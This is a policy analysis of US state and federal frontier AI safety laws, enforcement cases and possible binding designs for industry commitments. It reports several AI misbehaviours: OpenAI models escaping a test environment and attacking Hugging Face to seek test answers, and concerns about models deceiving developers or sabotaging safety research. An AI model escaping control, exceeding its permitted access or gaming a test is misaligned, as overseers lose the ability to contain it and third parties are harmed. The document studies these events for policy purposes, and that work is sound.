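- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it.

The public cannot obtain these reports through the state's records law. From 2027 the office will give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following its framework, so enforcement depends heavily on employees. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing staff who reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence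 that it would have taken the same action anyway.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a broken promise has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Penalties under SB 53

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents or failure to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

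A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. A single penalty would have little effect on the largest developers. The total could be much higher if the attorney general proved many violations, but the statute does not specify how to count them.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

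*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, finds that New York's amended law closely tracks California's SB 53 in many respects. The thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects a framework must cover, the rule on changing the framework and the ban on false statements are essentially the same. The laws differ mainly in reporting, penalties and supervision.

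| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
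| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | None in the act |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. This small difference in wording should make a vague framework easier to challenge in New York.

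A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people officials can contact. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the office does not have to approve the model. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Large developers share the cost of running the office.

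The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident, so New York can fill gaps in reporting without a new statute. Because this power concerns information, the office probably could not use it to set a minimum level of safety.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A decision by Anthropic in February 2026 shows how much it can matter that both laws let a company rewrite its framework.

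The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise applied even if Anthropic's competitors carried on.

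Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. Anthropic told Business Insider that it would no longer keep its promise to pause the scaling of models or delay their release if their abilities outpaced its safety measures. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation across the industry.

Anthropic kept the policy in revised form. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, procedures for publishing risk reports, rules for outside review of those reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

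Critics replied that a promise to stop is worth little if a company drops it when stopping becomes expensive. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be trusted. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but also praised its comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits. KQED reported that the index had found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

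SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks, but it did not require Anthropic to keep the promise. At most, Anthropic had to publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days, and it published the policy and an explanation the same day. If the old policy was legally binding, the attorney general could have sued over a breach of it before 24 February, but not over its removal.

SB 53 may also never have covered the promise. Anthropic still called the policy a "voluntary framework" in its February announcement, and the statute does not stop a company from keeping a modest framework for legal purposes alongside a more ambitious one. The company could then argue that only the modest framework was binding, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply to what it said about the more ambitious one.

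Companies have legitimate reasons to revise their frameworks. Models change quickly, and a safeguard that made sense in 2023 may be useless three years later. Companies would probably promise much less if every promise were permanent. But Anthropic made this change partly because it did not want to be constrained when its competitors were not, and SB 53 does not address that problem because it lets each competitor choose its own limits.

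### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in early February 2026.

OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities could be. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the framework, the company will not release a model rated "high" until it has safeguards in place. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as high-risk for cybersecurity, although OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

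The Midas Project argued that the rating also required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have introduced them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber capabilities could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

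OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such long-range autonomy, but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. These accounts come from Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

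The statute gives OpenAI only a partial defence, because its good-faith exception covers allegedly misleading statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required when OpenAI released the model. An explanation in a safety report might help the court interpret the framework, but it should not carry the same weight as an amendment made before the release.

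The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have taken public action over the model since. The Midas Project cannot itself seek the penalty.

Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The dispute may also give other developers a bad incentive to keep their thresholds and promises vague, because a company is much safer in court when the attorney general has nothing precise or firm to enforce.

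### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

A much more serious incident tested SB 53's reporting rules in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure how well they could hack. The models got out through a flaw in a service for downloading software. According to OpenAI, they then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

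OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said at a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The attack had not killed or injured anyone, or come close to causing $1 billion of damage.

KQED's second reason, that the statute excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, is more debatable. The exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and get round controls. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but it had not told them to leave the test environment.

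Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong but thinks more work remains. The attack is better evidence that more work remains than that the law is strong, because a company can lose control of its models and let them break into another business without having to report it under SB 53. New York's shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident.

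The duty to follow a framework does not depend on that definition. If a company's framework promises particular controls on internal tests, failing to apply them could violate SB 53 even when no reportable incident results.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

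The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

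The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. This may be partly because the attorney general can seek only a capped penalty under SB 53, whereas this suit also seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. Bonta does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53's penalty clause, so nobody yet knows how a court would interpret a company's framework.

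California also has some influence over OpenAI that it lacks over other developers. When the company restructured in October 2025, Attorney General Bonta's office negotiated concessions that it said would ensure OpenAI prioritised safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that his office is also building in-house AI expertise.

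### Consumer law as a second route

Laws against deceptive business practices are older and much broader than SB 53. They can apply to a company of any size and to promises in advertisements, interviews and blog posts. They still apply alongside SB 53, whose duties add to those in other laws.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The suit also alleges negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, including children, and whether OpenAI marketed it as safer than it was. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers in the autumn, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing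 cybersecurity incident notices*.

Deception claims work better against a company that falsely says it is doing something than against one that changes its policy. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the company misled people while the promise still stood.

Four nonprofits are making a more ambitious argument, which does not depend on a broken promise. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

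The groups rely on the same unfair competition law as Bonta. They argue that several of the companies' activities, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI, are unlawful business practices. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

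According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no court had ruled and no defendant had responded the day after the groups filed the suit. The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Private parties can normally use this law only if they have lost money or property, and a judge may be reluctant to freeze an industry that the legislature chose to regulate through disclosure. The case could also discourage executives from warning the public about their own products, since those warnings are evidence against them.

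Private groups might still be able to use the same law to enforce a safety framework. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but a group that had suffered a loss could argue that it was asking only for a court order to comply. New York more explicitly rules out private suits under the RAISE Act.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's criticism of "50 discordant" state standards.

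The order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to pass a statute that overrides it (preemption). State attorneys general have urged Congress to leave them free to regulate AI, and Bonta separately asked it to drop a proposed provision on the subject, according to the California Department of Justice. He has also warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because of its record of gridlock on data protection and AI.

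Congress had not passed a federal law on frontier AI when New York completed the RAISE Act in March 2026. Duball reports that by October, companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from the Trump administration. Because that framework is voluntary, it does not displace state law.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own, as long as the federal standard is at least as strict. That standard can be a nonbinding guidance document. A company that chooses to follow it counts as complying with California's reporting rules, but breaks California law if it then falls short of the federal guidance. New York has a similar clause, so both states could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against companies that opt in.

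The most damaging form of preemption for SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be a federal law that overrode state AI safety laws without replacing them. Keeping a safety framework would then be voluntary for the companies. Suits under general consumer law might survive, depending on how Congress worded the statute.

### Free-speech challenges

Companies could also argue that the disclosure rules violate their right to free speech, as manufacturers did successfully against part of the conflict minerals rule. No court appears to have ruled on this question for either SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

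The states have a reasonable answer to the objection that defeated the minerals label. A company writes its own framework and doesn't have to describe its products in words the government chose. Much of what it must report is also factual, such as whether outside evaluators took part in its tests.

The provisions at greatest legal risk are those that make a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could argue that a summary of catastrophic risks is similar, because experts disagree about how likely those risks are and the state defines which risks count as catastrophic. California could reply that a company's assessment of its own product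 is closer to a safety notice than to a political opinion.

If a court struck down the duty to publish, the duty to comply might survive, because under SB 53 the rest of the law stays in force when one part is invalid. But without published frameworks, outsiders such as the Midas Project would find it much harder to notice when a company broke its own.

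## Designs for a law that would bind AI companies to shared commitments

California and New York enforce the promises each company chooses to make. A legislature could instead enforce promises that companies made together, so no developer could reduce its obligations by rewriting its own framework. The best available text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty companies have signed since the Seoul summit of May 2024.

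### What a court could do with the Seoul commitments

The text, reproduced by AGORA, consists of an introduction, eight numbered paragraphs and some definitions. The promise in the introduction to publish a safety framework by February 2025 would be the easiest to enforce, because a judge would need only the date and the company's website. Most of the other promises combine something a court could check with something it could not.

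| Promise | What a court could check | What it would struggle to decide |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Whether the company assessed the model before release | What assessment is "appropriate" during training |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Whether thresholds exist, with reasons and examples | Whether they are strict enough |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Whether the company has explained this | Whether the safeguards will work |
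| IV. Stop if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Whether the company went ahead after finding a breach | Whether it should have found one |
| V. Keep investing in better methods | Very little | How much investment is enough |
| VI. Assign responsibilities and sufficient resources | Whether someone has the job | Whether the resources are sufficient |
| VII. Be open about how it carries out the commitments | Whether it has published anything | Whether its reasons for secrecy outweigh the public benefit |
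| VIII. Explain what role outsiders have, "if at all" | Whether the explanation exists | Nothing further, since "none" is an acceptable answer |

Paragraph IV, the promise to stop, could be the most powerful commitment, but the company sets the thresholds and usually decides whether a model has crossed them. A developer that tests carelessly may never find a breach, and would then be in a better legal position than a rival that tested thoroughly and found one. A statute would have to set minimum tests or have someone else do the testing.

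The introduction also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons. Anthropic, one of the original signatories, could cite this clause to defend its February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause. A legislature that wanted paragraph IV to bind companies under commercial pressure would have to delete the clause or require an official to approve such changes.

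The definition of "frontier AI" would also need replacing. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a dangerous model slightly behind the leader might not be covered. Existing statutes rely on the amount of computing power used in training, which a company can calculate in advance.

### How well companies have kept voluntary pledges

The most detailed evidence concerns the earlier White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the pledges. It scores each of the 16 signatories using only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Because it excludes press reports and leaks, each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

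The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. They may still have protected their weights, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories also do little model development, so this commitment hardly suited them.

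The study therefore measures what companies can show publicly, which is less than what they have done. It also cannot establish whether the pledges changed any company's behaviour, since a company might have tested its models without them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to different kinds of company, with a public report on what each signatory changed as a result. A law could avoid the security problem by requiring companies to report confidentially to a regulator.

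Other evidence is less complete but supports the same conclusion. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release had not yet done so. METR counted twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, a rough compliance rate of 60% for the promise that was easiest to keep.

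### Illustration 1: a ban on uncertified models

The three clauses that follow are illustrations written to expose the drafting problems, and no legislature is considering them. The first adapts the diamond laws:

> No person may offer a covered model to users in this country unless the authority of a participating state has issued a safety certificate for it and the certificate is on the public register. A material change to the model ends the certificate.

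A national AI agency would enforce the ban and keep the list of participating states. The verifier would be a government testing institute in the developer's home country. The law could set penalties of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, and allow orders requiring cloud companies and app stores to cut off access.

No such certificate exists. Governments would have to agree on the tests, the pass mark and who could issue it, and find a way to link each certificate to a particular model. Unlike a sealed parcel of diamonds, which stays the same in transit, a model can be retrained every week. The certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, but even a trivial update would change it, so the law would have to define which changes matter.

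Deciding which models to cover is also difficult. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that computing power can be measured and known before training, but calls it a screen, not a definition of risk. Developers can stay just under a threshold, and more efficient methods make it outdated. Later training that uses little computing power can also change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold.

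Even under a well-drafted ban on sales, officials could not recall a model once people had downloaded its weights. The ban also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's models carried it out during an internal test.

A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came close to this design within one country. It would have required advanced models to undergo government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

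The best-known international version is *International Governance of Civilian AI*, an August 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, for meeting agreed standards of oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate their developers, just as diamond-producing countries had a commercial reason to join the Kimberley Process.

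Certifying countries avoids having an international body inspect every model, but it shares the Kimberley Process's main weakness, since a certificate would be only as reliable as the government that issued it and governments would find it hard to suspend a powerful member. The import ban would also be much harder to apply than the diamond ban, because customs officers can recognise a rough diamond but cannot tell from a car part whether its designer used an uncertified model.

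### Trade rules for models delivered online

The WTO waiver for conflict diamonds would not help an AI law, because it set aside rules on goods. A model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which also generally requires members to treat each other's suppliers equally. Article VII of that agreement lets a member recognise another country's certificates, but the member must give others an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve recognition too. A law that recognised certificates only from a closed group of countries would therefore risk a challenge. It would be easier to defend if the group published its criteria for joining.

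The closest precedent is Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to American restrictions on online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero, which broke the market-access promise the United States had made for that sector. It accepted that the restrictions could be necessary to protect public morals, but rejected that defence because the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

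An AI law could rely on similar exceptions for protecting human life or essential security. The gambling case suggests the law would need to apply the same tests to domestic and foreign models, with no exemption for a favored domestic company. Governments could also seek a new waiver, as they did for diamonds. The practical risk is smaller than in 2005, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

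### Illustration 2: a duty to join an oversight body

The second clause adapts the Swiss act on security companies:

> A covered developer must be a certified member of the Frontier AI Oversight Association and comply with the Seoul commitments as published on 21 May 2024. The Agency may adopt later versions by regulation. An expulsion takes effect when the Agency confirms it.

The Association's inspectors would verify compliance, with access to laboratories, test records and unreleased models. A developer that operated without membership would pay a daily fine. If the Agency confirmed a developer's expulsion, that developer could not release new models until it was readmitted.

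This design binds the company and not just a particular model, so it could cover internal testing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly recommended that a law on frontier AI cover large developers instead of models or uses. The clause also avoids two gaps in the Swiss rules by requiring certified membership and giving officials a role in every expulsion.

However, no suitable association exists. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group in which governments and campaigners have no vote. A suitable one would need a constitution like that of the Code Association, technical staff whom AI companies would otherwise hire, and a contract with each member that gave it the right to inspect. It would also need penalties short of expulsion. Expelling a security firm with thirty guards causes little disruption, but expelling OpenAI would affect more than a billion users, so the board would be very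 reluctant to do it.

### How much power a private body may hold

In the United States, such a law would also have to satisfy constitutional limits on giving public power to private groups. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with unions representing most miners, set maximum hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some businesses regulate competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

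An association in which Google and OpenAI voted on binding rules for a smaller rival would have the same defect. But Congress can give private groups a subordinate role. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a replacement coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

Courts have recently considered how much control officials must have. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down a law that let a private authority write national horseracing rules. The Federal Trade Commission could check whether the rules complied with the statute but could not reject them for being unwise. Congress quickly gave the commission power to change the rules, and the court accepted the revised rulemaking arrangement in 2024. It still objected to the authority's enforcement powers, which two other appeals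 courts had upheld. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the disputes back for reconsideration, after ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that a private company could help run a telephone subsidy as long as the government agency made the final decisions.

US law already requires stockbrokers to belong to a private body, FINRA. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm under its fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The illustration therefore allows expulsion only if the Agency confirms it.

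The same cases support referring to a fixed version of the commitments, since a law that automatically included later revisions would let the signatories write American law. Under the rules on federal publications, a regulation that incorporates an outside document likewise covers only the edition that officials approved. The Agency would have to adopt each revision separately, which is slow but gives the public a chance to object.

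### Illustration 3: a legal benefit for using private verifiers

A third clause would leave companies free to choose:

> In a claim for harm caused by a covered model, the court must presume that the developer took reasonable care if a recognised verifier had certified the model in the previous six months and the developer had given the verifier full and accurate information. The claimant may rebut the presumption.

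A state agency would keep a list of recognised verifiers and could remove bad ones. A developer that misled a verifier would lose the presumption and pay a fine. A developer that refused certification would not be fined, but it would have to defend itself in court without the presumption.

An early version of California Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that if a certified model caused injury or property damage, its developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless proven otherwise. Lawmakers later removed the presumption and renamed the bodies independent verification organizations.

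Governor Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier and when to suspend one. Verifiers may accept payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

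That wording gives developers little reason to pay for an audit, since they could probably have offered the same evidence without the law. The law is mainly valuable for building an auditing profession that later laws could use. On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

There are good arguments for leaving out the presumption against liability. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) maintains that compliance should not create immunity, a safe harbour or such a presumption. With a presumption, people injured by a model would have to disprove an audit that relied on information they had never seen. ARI also argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent private market for this checking exists yet, so government should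 do it at first and hand it over gradually.

Experience with other certificates supports this caution. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) used management research to identify two common failures: companies display the certificate without really changing their practices, or the scheme misses its goals even when they comply. The first failure is more likely when a developer chooses and pays its own verifier, because a strict verifier may lose clients.

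### The FRONTIER Act

A more ambitious bill in Congress would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a first draft in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it would override so many state AI laws. In July the two representatives introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act.

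The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the duty in California's SB 53 to publish and follow a safety framework, and adds three provisions. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they had followed their own framework. "Very large" developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that Illinois's legislature had already passed SB 315, a bill requiring outside audits.

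A company counts as very large if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Its verifier would report to the company and the government at least every six months, and more often if new information undermined an earlier finding. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

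The bill penalises companies that fail to hire a verifier, grant access or respond, by up to $1 million for each violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of refusal could cost a company up to $365 million. The bill does not directly penalise a company for rejecting the verifier's advice, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's definition.

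Verifiers would have to decide whether a framework ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. This standard would be very hard to apply, because a verifier would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits that the developer has an incentive to exaggerate. A sufficiently useful model could also pass with a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

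Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed verifiers can adapt as capabilities and best practices change, whereas technical standards written into a statute would not. The constitutional case for this design is also fairly strong, because the government licenses the verifiers and keeps the power to punish.

The bill would make verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes unless claimants proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The threat of losing their licence would partly replace the threat of a lawsuit. A verifier would normally lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

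The bill's drafters seem to share the doubts about whether enough verifiers exist. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government has licensed one with capacity to take on the work, and GAO would report on the market every year.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses.

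### Pressure without a statute

The Trump administration has controlled the release of some models without any new law. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order also told them to design a system through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered. The government would get access to covered models up to 30 days before release.

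Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Just Security points out that a compulsory system would have needed authority from Congress, which the order did not invoke.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), and Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models from the market altogether. Both models returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

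The legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the rules are hard to apply to a chatbot, because officials had said that potential access to information is not a release. The government could have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created the relevant category.

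On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations that officials had vetted. It did so under government pressure but without a formal ban, and said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that it was not.

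These episodes show that a government can act much faster through pressure than through legislation. Within four weeks of the order, it had changed how two leading companies released their models. But outsiders could not tell what standard the companies had to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model.

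The voluntary framework has not resolved this criticism. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. A secret standard cannot reassure the public, and a company cannot easily challenge it in court. By comparison, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state in writing the conditions for lifting it and, at least in its final form, the facts behind it.

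### The case against making the pledges binding

Companies may promise less if they know that a court will enforce their promises. Under the Seoul commitments, each company could easily do this by raising its thresholds until the thresholds no longer restricted anything. A legal minimum, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would limit this, but companies could still drop promises that went beyond the minimum. They might also refuse to sign anything specific at the next summit.

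The Kimberley Process suggests that this danger is real but manageable. Its negotiators expected governments to turn the text into law and still agreed on an import ban, though they defined conflict diamonds narrowly.

The survival of that definition shows that a law can also make a weak standard permanent. Cihon and colleagues recommend that certification schemes emphasise lasting requirements, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical ones as AI changes. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this advice by requiring officials to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. However, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rule-making power as narrow, and one of its limits is a serious flaw. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but never lower them. If more efficient training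 let a smaller developer build an equally dangerous model, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Binding rules may also favour large firms. The six companies that scored best on the White House pledges are among the world's richest developers, and they already employ people to write safety reports. The same paperwork would be much more expensive for a start-up. An association dominated by established companies could add to their advantage by setting entry conditions that suited its members. The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies from the most demanding duties, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do. This protects competition but leaves some risk, since a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

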